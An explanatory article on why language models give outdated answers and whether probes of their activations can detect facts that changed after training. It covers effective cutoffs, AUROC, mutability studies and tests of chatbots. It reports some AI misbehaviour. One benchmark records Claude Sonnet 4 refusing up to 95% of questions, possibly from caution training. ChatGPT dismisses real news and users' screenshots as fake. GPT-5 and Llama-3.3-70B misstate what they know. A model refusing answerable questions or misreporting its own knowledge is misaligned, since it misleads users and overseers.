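# Stale knowledge in language models: whether facts that changed after training can be detected from a model's internal representations

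## Why models give outdated answers, and how a probe reads a model's internal state

Language models are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict the next word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use them to answer questions. The text ends at some date, so a model can give an answer that is no longer true, with no sign that anything is wrong. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026, first version) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which names Tom Wolf when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Meta trained the model on text up to September 2022, when Wolf was governor, but Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023.

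A web search would catch the error, but searching for every question takes time and money, so it would help to know which questions need a search. Elbadry and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

### How facts get into a model's weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage of text, and the developers adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For nearly eight years, news stories and Wikipedia pages described Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania. After training on enough of these sentences, the model treats "Wolf" as the likely continuation of "The governor of Pennsylvania is". The model has no separate entry for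 this fact, as a database would, and no record of when anyone last checked it.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the vast majority of providers do not change a model's weights after release. Web pages about Pennsylvania now name Shapiro as governor, but updating those pages does not change Llama-2, which computes the same probabilities for the same prompt as it did on the day of its release.

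A model can also give an outdated answer when the newer fact is in its training data, because a large amount of old text can outweigh a little new text. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, noted that training generally ignores the date of each document. One article may say LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and another that he plays for the Lakers, with no indication of which came later. They trained Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018 without dates and compared it with versions each specialised in a single year. The undated model did better on facts that had held for a long time and worse on facts that had held for less than five years. On questions that a date-aware model got right and the undated one got wrong, the undated model often named whoever had been more prominent over the training period.

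### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge actually reaches, can be earlier and can differ by subject. For this reason, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed both a training data cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

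A model's training cutoff shows up clearly in its forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models on forecasting questions from before and after their cutoffs. It measures error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Error jumps by 0.13 or more at each model's own cutoff, which is September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so harder questions can't explain the jumps.

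Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data*. They define it separately for each source, as the date of the version that the model fits best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every copy. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually occur, so a model trained mostly on the 2019 text of an article should have its lowest perplexity on a copy from 2019. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest perplexity, averaged over the articles.

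For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the curve's lowest point fell in March 2020, as expected. For the RedPajamas model, it fell in mid-2019, even though the training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues examined that data, which is public, and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages in which even a recent crawl contains a lot of old material. Deduplication, which should remove repeated text, had missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

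A comparison between two versions of the Pythia model supports this explanation. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times by design. When developers trained Pythia on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The amount of training text from each date seems to matter more than the date of the newest document.

A newer method gives different dates for some of the same models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the opening "In [year] there" and looked for the first year at which verbs like "is" and "will" became likelier than "was" and "were". Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, verb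 tense gave 2022 and perplexity gave May 2019. This is a fair criticism of perplexity as a way to date the end of training, but Cheng and colleagues used it to find which Wikipedia text the model fits. The two results are compatible, because a model can use tenses as if the date were close to its cutoff and still reproduce encyclopedia text that is years older.

Perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary questions instead. It asks 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen because nobody could have answered them reliably beforehand. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average grade shifts. Several models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from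 then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues say the first may mark the end of an initial phase of training, with only partial updates after it.

A model's first drop may not mark the end of a training phase. At least eleven of the tested models, from nine developers, have their first drop in the same eight days of February 2023, and it would be odd for nine developers to have ended a training phase in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in what web crawls captured around then, would explain this more easily. Refusals also make the drops harder to interpret, because they can come from training in caution as well as from missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in its best period, 47% in the middle one and 95% in the last.

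There is stronger evidence that a model's effective cutoff depends on the subject matter. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on dated American financial facts, such as monthly inflation figures and month-end share prices. For numerical facts, they counted only months in which repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy held up until the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, although Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 and the model's accuracy on the news questions in *LLMLagBench* dropped in February and September 2023. Its effective cutoffs for financial facts and news are thus about two years apart. Paleka and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past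 its stated cutoff.

This matters for research on outdated answers, which has to sort facts by whether they changed after a model's cutoff. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive in mid-2023. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff is late enough that it should give the new name, but if its knowledge of companies thins out earlier, it will give the old one. A researcher who relies on the stated cutoff will then label the fact "unchanged", even though the model behaves as it does for changed facts.

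### Four answers that look alike

Drift is a change in the true answer to a question after a model's cutoff. The Pennsylvania case shows how drift affects an answer and how hard it is to distinguish from other things. In the table, only the stale answer comes from Elbadry and colleagues; the other rows are illustrations.

| Question | Model's answer | True answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
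| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2018? | Tom Wolf | Tom Wolf | Correct |
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Tom Wolf | Josh Shapiro | Stale: once true, true no longer |
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Someone who never held the office | Josh Shapiro | Confabulated: never true |
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2018? | Tom Corbett | Tom Wolf | Right for another year |

A user without a reference book can't tell these cases apart from the names alone. "Corbett" is wrong for 2018 because he left office in January 2015. The training data covered 2018, so the model made this error by picking the wrong period, not because something changed after the cutoff. A drift detector should therefore flag "Wolf" in 2024 but not "Corbett" in 2018, even though both answers name a former governor.

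Sorting answers this way requires dated records. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) sorted answers from 24 models about 130 facts, using the start and end dates in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In December 2023, the chat version of Llama-2 gave a current answer for 51% of the facts, an outdated one for 37% and an irrelevant one for 12%. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the best result, so a single wording would score lower. Their "outdated" group includes both answers that became outdated after the model's training cutoff and answers that were already outdated by then, which the model could in principle have got right.

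### The residual stream and the linear probe

Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking Wikidata. Distinguishing them from the model's internal state would require some difference in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular question. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every prompt.

Llama-2 and the other models in this line of research are transformers, a design that processes text as a sequence of tokens. For each token the model carries a vector, in Llama-2-7B a list of 4,096 numbers, through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them:

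$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{the layer's output}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers also move information between tokens, so by the later layers the vector at the end of the question can reflect the state, the office and the year together. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token, and "Wolf" gets the highest probability.

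A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors, $h$, and predicts a yes-or-no label from it:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps $w \cdot h + b$ to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy vector $h = (1, 0.5)$ and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 73%. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it.

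To build a drift probe, researchers run many questions through the model and save the vector from a chosen layer for each. They also give each question a drift label, which is yes if the true answer changed after that model's cutoff and no otherwise. They then fit $w$ and $b$, without changing the language model, so that $p$ is high for the questions labelled yes and low for the rest.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so with only a few thousand training questions (Elbadry and colleagues had 3,511 in total), it can fit the training labels very well by accident. Researchers therefore test it on held-out questions, which were not used in training. Even then, if the training set contains Pennsylvania's governor in 2023 and the held-out set contains Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, the probe can succeed by relying on the word "Pennsylvania". Elbadry and colleagues avoid this by keeping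 all questions about one fact in the same set.

### Scoring a probe

The usual score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores five held-out questions:

| Question | Did the answer change after the cutoff? | Probe score |
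|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.6 |
| C | No | 0.7 |
| D | No | 0.3 |
| E | No | 0.2 |

Pairing each changed fact (A and B) with each unchanged one (C, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores higher than C, D and E, while B scores higher than D and E but lower than C. The probe therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

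AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by the alarm threshold or by how common changed facts are. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still raise mostly false alarms in practice when few facts have changed. Suppose a detector catches 80% of changed facts and wrongly flags 20% of unchanged ones. On 1,000 questions, of which 50 have changed answers, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five is correct.

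### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. The residual stream carries much that correlates with the label, and a probe will learn whatever helps it predict that label. For example, the probe could rely on the year in the question. A question about 2024 is more likely than one about 2015 to have an answer that changed after a 2022 cutoff, so a probe that detected only the year would do better than chance.

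To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes too. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for the link between years and verb tense. In the middle layers of OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction at the last token of the year. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense switched to match, which is evidence that the model uses this information. The corresponding test for outdated answers has so far found no such effect. In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction associated with staleness from Llama-2's activations, and none of the 300 answers changed.

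The first question is whether a probe can predict drift from a model's activations on facts the probe was not trained on. Elbadry and colleagues report that it can, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. The second question is what information the probe uses. It could be the year in the question, the fact that governors change more often than capitals, or some trace of where the model's own knowledge ends.

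## What a model could know about a change it never saw

Suppose a developer finishes training a language model in June, and a football club dismisses its coach in August. The dismissal does not change the model's weights. It also does not change the activations for the question "Who coaches the club?", which depend only on the weights and the prompt. A probe computes its score from those activations, so it gives the same score whether or not the club dismissed the coach.

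This argument from information applies to any drift probe, as long as the training data really ends at the cutoff. The weights depend on text from before the cutoff, and the drift label depends on events after it. The most a probe can get from the activations is therefore an estimate of

$$P(\text{the answer changed} \mid \text{text before the cutoff, the question})$$

which is a forecast.

Later events can also influence a probe's score through its training labels, which researchers make from later records. If many governments in the training questions changed hands in 2024, the probe may learn to give high scores to questions about governments in 2024. Keeping all questions about one fact in the same set, as Elbadry and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this.

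If the training data has no record of a change, a probe that predicts drift on new facts must be using something else. It could use a forecast based on how often such facts change, or cues in the question, such as its year. But the training data may include text from after the stated cutoff, in which case the probe could be using a record of the change.

### A forecast from rates of change

Football clubs change coaches more often than they change owners. Suppose a club's coach changes at a rate of 0.5 a year (once every two years on average) and its owner at a rate of 0.05 a year (once every twenty years). These rates are invented, although coaches and owners are two of the four kinds of fact in Elbadry and colleagues' questions. If changes come at random at a steady rate $r$, the chance of at least one change in $t$ years is $1 - e^{-rt}$. Two years after the cutoff, this gives

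$$\text{coach: } 1 - e^{-0.5 \times 2} = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

$$\text{owner: } 1 - e^{-0.05 \times 2} = 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.10$$

With 100 questions of each kind, the expected numbers are:

| Kind of fact | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 63 | 37 |
| Owner | 10 | 90 |

Now take a detector that recognises only the kind of fact, and gives every coach question a high score and every owner question a low one. Pairing each of the 73 changed facts with each of the 127 unchanged ones gives 9,271 pairs:

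| Changed fact | Unchanged fact | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | Owner | 63 × 90 = 5,670 | Right order |
| Coach | Coach | 63 × 37 = 2,331 | Tie |
| Owner | Owner | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| Owner | Coach | 10 × 37 = 370 | Wrong order |

A tie counts as half a correct pair, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{5{,}670 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2{,}331 + 900)}{9{,}271} \approx 0.79$$

The detector reaches 0.79 without information about any particular club. Among coaches alone, it would score 0.5.

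A detector can score higher if it also uses the year in the question. Suppose half the questions ask about one year after the cutoff and half about four years after. The chance of a change is then 39% after one year and 86% after four for coaches, and 5% and 18% for owners. A detector that recognises only the kind of fact has an AUROC of 0.78 on these questions, while one that ranks them by these four percentages reaches 0.86. Elbadry and colleagues' probes scored 0.80 to 0.93. Because the rates here are invented, we can't use them to estimate how well a forecast would do on Elbadry and colleagues' questions, but the example shows that an AUROC in this range isn't enough to rule out forecasting.

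Forecasts like this are already in use outside language models. *HALO* (2025) describes a method for cleaning up databases of dated facts by estimating a half-life for each fact and filtering the fact out once its estimated validity falls below a threshold. At the invented rates above, the half-life would be about 1.4 years for a coach and 14 years for an owner.

Some changes are more predictable than the average rate of change suggests. Pennsylvania bars governors from serving a third consecutive term, and Tom Wolf won a second in 2018. Text from before September 2022 was therefore enough to work out that Wolf wouldn't be governor in 2024, though not who would be.

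Dhingra and colleagues ran an early test of whether models make forecasts of this kind. As the argument from information implies, none of their T5 models could give the new answer to questions whose answers changed after the training period. They also took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the probability of the 2018 answer. This probability fell for all the models. In the model trained with dates, it fell faster for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had only one.

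They also wrote 86 questions about future locations, such as the host city of the NBA All-Star Game and the city where the Space Needle will be. Models trained on news from 2010 to 2018 were most uncertain about things that change often and least uncertain about things that never change. A T5 model without the news training had the same low uncertainty about all of them. The test is small, and some questions have a larger number of plausible answers, which raises uncertainty regardless of how often the answer changes. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from ordinary text how often things change.

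### Cues in the question

A probe may be able to make a forecast from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) raises this problem for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A model's activations contain information about both the question, such as its subject, and the model, such as whether it has learned the answer. On one common dataset, Llama-3-8B got nearly all the questions right in some subject areas and nearly all wrong in others, so a probe could do well there by recognising the subject area.

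Seo and colleagues estimate the model's contribution by subtraction:

$$\text{score from model information} \approx \text{full score} - \text{score from question information}$$

The problem is worse for drift because a single model has the same cutoff for every question, so whether a question counts as drifted depends only on the question and the historical record. A separate program that reads the question text could learn the same rates and years as the probe. A high AUROC on one model therefore can't show that the probe uses anything specific to that model, so researchers also compare models with different cutoffs.

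Subtraction may not answer the question either, because it treats the two kinds of information as separate contributions. In drift they interact, because the year 2023 suggests a change for a model whose data ends in 2022 but not for one whose data ends in 2024.

### Text from after the cutoff

A model may also have seen the change during fine-tuning, the further round of training that usually turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning can use newer text than the original training did. Meta states that some of Llama-2's fine-tuning data runs to July 2023, six months after Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania. A few mentions of Shapiro might not change the model's answer but still leave a trace that a probe could detect.

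A model that gives an outdated answer may still have the newer fact in its weights. *When Facts Change* (2025) compares models' answers to open and multiple-choice questions about the same changing facts. In 32% to 45% of cases, models gave an outdated answer to the open question but picked the current one from a list. Some of these picks will be lucky guesses. The rest suggest that the weights contain the newer fact, but that the model produces the older one when it has no options to choose from.

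In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues suggest that models encode "partial evidence of the current answer" for facts that changed after the cutoff. If the change was unexpected, that evidence would have to come from text written after it, but evidence of a scheduled change could come from earlier text. For example, both main candidates in Pennsylvania's 2022 election had won their nominations by May.

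### Whether models encode which facts change

A model can forecast from rates of change only if it represents mutability, meaning how prone a kind of fact is to change. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this in *MULAN*. They built about 47,000 incomplete statements from Wikidata, covering 35 kinds of fact. Twelve kinds have one permanent answer, such as a person's place of birth. Thirteen have answers that change, such as a team's head coach. The other ten have several permanent answers, such as the languages a person speaks. These ten serve as a control because training text names many coaches for one team, and a model could treat coaches differently from birthplaces merely because there are more of them.

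The experiments used six models with about 7 billion weights each: LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon, plus a version of each fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the results for the two Llama-2 models. Confidence is the probability of the answer's first token. Updates are explained below.

| Measure and model | One permanent answer | Several permanent answers | Changing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
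| Confidence, Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Confidence, Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Successful updates, Llama-2 | 57% | 65% | 73% |
| Successful updates, Llama-2-Chat | 40% | 39% | 53% |

All six models were least confident about facts that change. This is weak evidence that they represent whether a fact can change, because they also answered questions about these facts much less accurately, and the people and places involved were less well known.

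The probe results are stronger. Fierro and colleagues completed each statement with an answer, ran it through the model and took the last layer's vector for the last token. They trained a linear probe to separate changing facts from permanent ones and tested it on kinds of fact absent from its training set. For example, they trained it on birthplaces and head coaches and tested it on capitals and sports team membership. Accuracy was typically 0.85 to 0.89 when the permanent facts had one answer, and 0.74 to 0.88 when they had several.

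Three checks address simpler explanations:

- **Wording.** A classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates had an accuracy of 0.64 for facts with one permanent answer and 0.60 for facts with several.
- **Memorisation.** Fierro and colleagues labelled each kind of fact "changing" or "permanent" at random and measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with a probe's help. Fewer bits mean that the probe finds the labels easier to learn. For Llama-2, in the comparison with single-answer facts, the real labels took 537 bits and the random ones 4,722.
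- **Fame.** Within one group of subjects of similar fame, the probes were right about 85% to 95% of the time, while a rule based on fame alone would have been right 46% of the time.

The probe may still rely partly on the type of answer. In its training set, two of the three changing kinds of fact, coaches and heads of government, have people as answers, and none of the single-answer kinds do. Labeling a fact changeable whenever its answer is a person would score about 0.7 on the test set. That is better than the wording classifier but much worse than the probes, so the models do seem to represent something close to mutability.

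It is less clear how far this extends beyond Wikidata. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reports that a text classifier based on MULAN's categories did worse than random guessing on real users' questions. Some of the "permanent" facts, such as a town's sister cities, can change.

Finally, Fierro and colleagues tested whether changing facts are easier to update. They gave each model a prompt such as "Imagine that the head coach is [new name]. Then the head coach is" for facts it had answered correctly and confidently, and checked whether it gave the new name. Four of the six models gave the new answer most often for changing facts. LLaMA did the reverse, and Alpaca, its fine-tuned version, scored about the same on changing facts as on those with several permanent answers.

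Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, concluded the opposite, that changing facts are harder to update. They measured how far a passage with a different answer shifted a model's whole distribution of answers. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, applied this measure to the DYNAMICQA and MULAN datasets. On DYNAMICQA, Llama-2-Chat's answers shifted slightly less for changing facts (6.6) than for static ones (6.9). On MULAN, they shifted more for changing facts (7.1) than for single-answer ones (6.0). The direction of the difference also reversed between the datasets for two other models.

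The measure was the same, so the difference must come from the data. DYNAMICQA classes a fact as changeable if Wikipedia editors have often revised it, so even the name of a film's director can count. Dey and colleagues point out that such facts are stable and that the edits often only clear up an ambiguity. DYNAMICQA is therefore a poor test of whether facts are changeable, and its result is weak evidence against Fierro and colleagues' conclusion. It does show that researchers can get either result depending on which facts they class as changeable.

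### Likely to change, probably changed, changed

MULAN's labels apply to whole kinds of fact, so its probe never had to tell a coach who had left from one who had stayed. Its results support only the weakest of three claims that are easy to confuse:

| What the model encodes | What this requires | Could a frozen model support it? |
|---|---|---|
| This fact is likely to change at some point | How often such facts change | Yes |
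| This fact has probably changed by now | The rate of change and the time since the cutoff | Yes, as a forecast |
| This fact has changed | Evidence of the particular change | Only if the training text or the prompt contains it |

The middle claim also involves elapsed time. Who coaches a team is equally changeable one week and four years after the cutoff, but the coach is much less likely to have left after one week. To make this forecast, a model would need some representation of where its own knowledge ends and a date, either from the question or from its internal estimate of the present year. A probe trained on one model's drift labels can learn which years count as late for that model, even if the model doesn't represent its own cutoff.

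Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their knowledge is "likely out-of-date", which is the middle claim. Calling the probe a drift detector makes it easy to mistake this for the last claim.

A natural test is to compare facts of the same kind in the same year, such as two coaches, one of whom has left. A detector that uses only how often facts of that kind change would do no better than chance. A score above chance still wouldn't prove that the model had recorded the change, because the detector could be using details such as a coach's age, recent results or contract to forecast it.

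### The value of a forecast

Deciding whether to run a web search doesn't require proof that an answer has changed. In the example with coaches and owners two years after the cutoff, searching only for the coaches would catch 63 of the 73 changed facts with half as many searches as checking both groups.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested this approach on real questions. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the durations of past facts to predict how long a fact stays true. They then tested question-answering systems from 2018 on 322 questions, using the correct answers as of 2021, by which time 157 had changed. They multiplied each system's confidence in an answer by the predicted chance that the fact would last at least three years.

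Using the forecast to adjust a T5-based system's confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131. Setting confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed would have reduced it to 0.116, so the forecast achieved most of the improvement possible from knowing which answers had changed. Part of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, since lowering it equally on every question reduced the gap to 0.180. The forecast didn't help the system rank its correct answers above its wrong ones, as the AUROC was 0.766 before the adjustment and 0.765 after.

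Zhang and Choi also used the forecast to decide when their system should consult a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. It did so only when the forecast probability that a fact had changed was at least 50%, which was the case for 46% of the questions. The system answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 17.4% when it never consulted Wikipedia and 19.6% when it always did. The lead over always consulting it amounts to about three questions, but the system made less than half as many searches.

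Forecasts can miss unexpected changes. Zhang and Choi note that if a fact usually lasts a decade but changes after a year, their system may stay confident in the old answer. Their duration model uses only the text of the question and answer, not the question-answering system's activations. A drift probe would have to beat a text-only forecast like this one to justify the extra work of reading a model's internal state.

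## What models' answers and stated confidence reveal

Besides making a text-only forecast, people can examine a model's output instead of reading its activations. A user can see how firmly a chatbot answers, ask how sure it is, or repeat the question and compare the answers. Developers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to its words.

### Chatbots that can search the web

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Marcus quotes this answer in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, along with a similar one from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Claude and Google's chatbot did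 not make the mistake.

Users had the same experience. Some showed ChatGPT screenshots of the news, and it dismissed them as fakes or rumours, according to Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report. ChatGPT still gave the old answer even though the prompts contained evidence of the change.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its weights could not contain information about the raid. Without a search, it had no more evidence for this raid than for an invented one, and a firm denial would have looked the same in both cases. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT Wired's question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*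 (2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Companies do not disclose how their chatbots make these decisions. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

Chatbots can give outdated answers even when they search the web. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* asked three chatbots five questions about recent news. ChatGPT answered all five correctly, Gemini four and Claude two. Claude named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. It also named Claude Opus 5 as Anthropic's newest public flagship, although the same answer mentioned Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out that month. The tested model, Claude 4.6, was older than Fable 5.1, so it must have found that name by searching and then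 drawn the wrong conclusion. Five questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but they show that an outdated answer can come from old weights, a search that never ran, or a misread search result. Researchers therefore have to turn search off to study the weights alone.

### Knowing the new map and giving the old one

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 larger ones and left the other 11 unchanged. An address that used to be in Bình Dương province, for example, is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Official tables give the new location of every old address, so the right answers are hard to dispute.

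Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. They asked each question in three versions: a plain one, one that began "as of" a month after the 2025 reform, and one that began "after the 2025 reorganization". They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question named the reorganization. At least 20 models met this threshold. Yet on the plain question, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only the date raised six of the 20 to 100%.

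Adding a date to the question tests whether a model that gives an outdated answer has also learned the current one. The date contains no information about the merger or the provinces, so a model that has learned only the old map cannot use it to work out the new one. If the answer changes to the new province, the model must have already learned the new map, even though it gave the old answer when the question had no date.

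| Plain question | Question with a date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old province | New province | The model has the new map but gives the old one by default |
| Old province | Old province | The model lacks the new map, or the date did not bring it out |
| New province | New province | The model has the new map and uses it |

A model could also switch by guessing, and mentioning the reorganization makes guesses more likely. MiniMax-M3, which fell short of the 50% threshold, went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganization, perhaps by naming a plausible merger partner. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that seemed to guess this way stayed between 1% and 8%. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the effect of the date as the better estimate.

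To check whether models were copying the old province from the address, the researchers also removed it and kept only the ward and district. On the plain question, 19 of the 20 models still gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time, so they were recalling the old map.

An old address names a district that no longer exists, so a reader could take the question to be about the old map. To test whether this explained the outdated answers, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the ambiguity seems to explain those two models' outdated answers. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%. Fable 5.1 had also been less misleading on the original plain questions, because 70%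 of its answers gave the old province and then mentioned the change.

A date works less well in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's question, than in the question itself. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers, even though the system prompt stated today's date. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Dates also lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on addresses in unchanged provinces by roughly 20 percentage points, because the models wrongly placed some of them in a neighbouring province.

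The drift label for the questions behind these outdated answers is "no", because a model that learned about the reform from its training data has a cutoff after the change. A detector that predicted drift labels perfectly would therefore flag none of these answers.

Researchers can't tell the two causes apart without a prompt that brings out the newer answer. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the research organisation Cochrane had changed its verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would pick it about 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models had memorised old verdicts. Most of the verdicts had also changed before the models' cutoffs. Vladika and colleagues found that the public training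 data of one model, OLMo 2, mentions older reviews more often than newer ones, so old text may be outweighing new text here too.

### What models claim to know

If a model could report where its knowledge ends, users could ignore its answers beyond that point. Qian and colleagues tested such reports on the 2,226 dated financial facts they used to find effective cutoffs. For example, a model had to choose among four values for the US inflation rate in June 2023. Each value appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess by a model that does not know. A separate question without these statements tested whether the model could pick the right value. Random guessing would be correct about 27% of the time.

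| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know | Accuracy on facts it claimed to know | Accuracy on facts it said it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The first column covers only the 1,340 facts that count as tests of knowledge, while the second covers all 2,226.

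Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5 also answered correctly on many facts it claimed not to know. It denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess. Across all the share prices, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know 5%. Its claims were a much better guide to where its knowledge ended, since it claimed to know almost none of the facts from after that point.

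Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error, which makes outdated answers harder to catch. Its responses still indicated knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

The wording of a question can also change a model's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. Qian and colleagues told models to assume it was the end of the month before each fact and to predict the value. GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

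Unlike stale facts, these facts do not change. A model that has learned the inflation rate first published for June 2023 can always correctly claim to know it. A model that names Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor also learned a fact, but its claim to know who is governor stopped being correct in January 2023. A model could therefore be confident in a stale answer even if its claims perfectly matched what it had learned.

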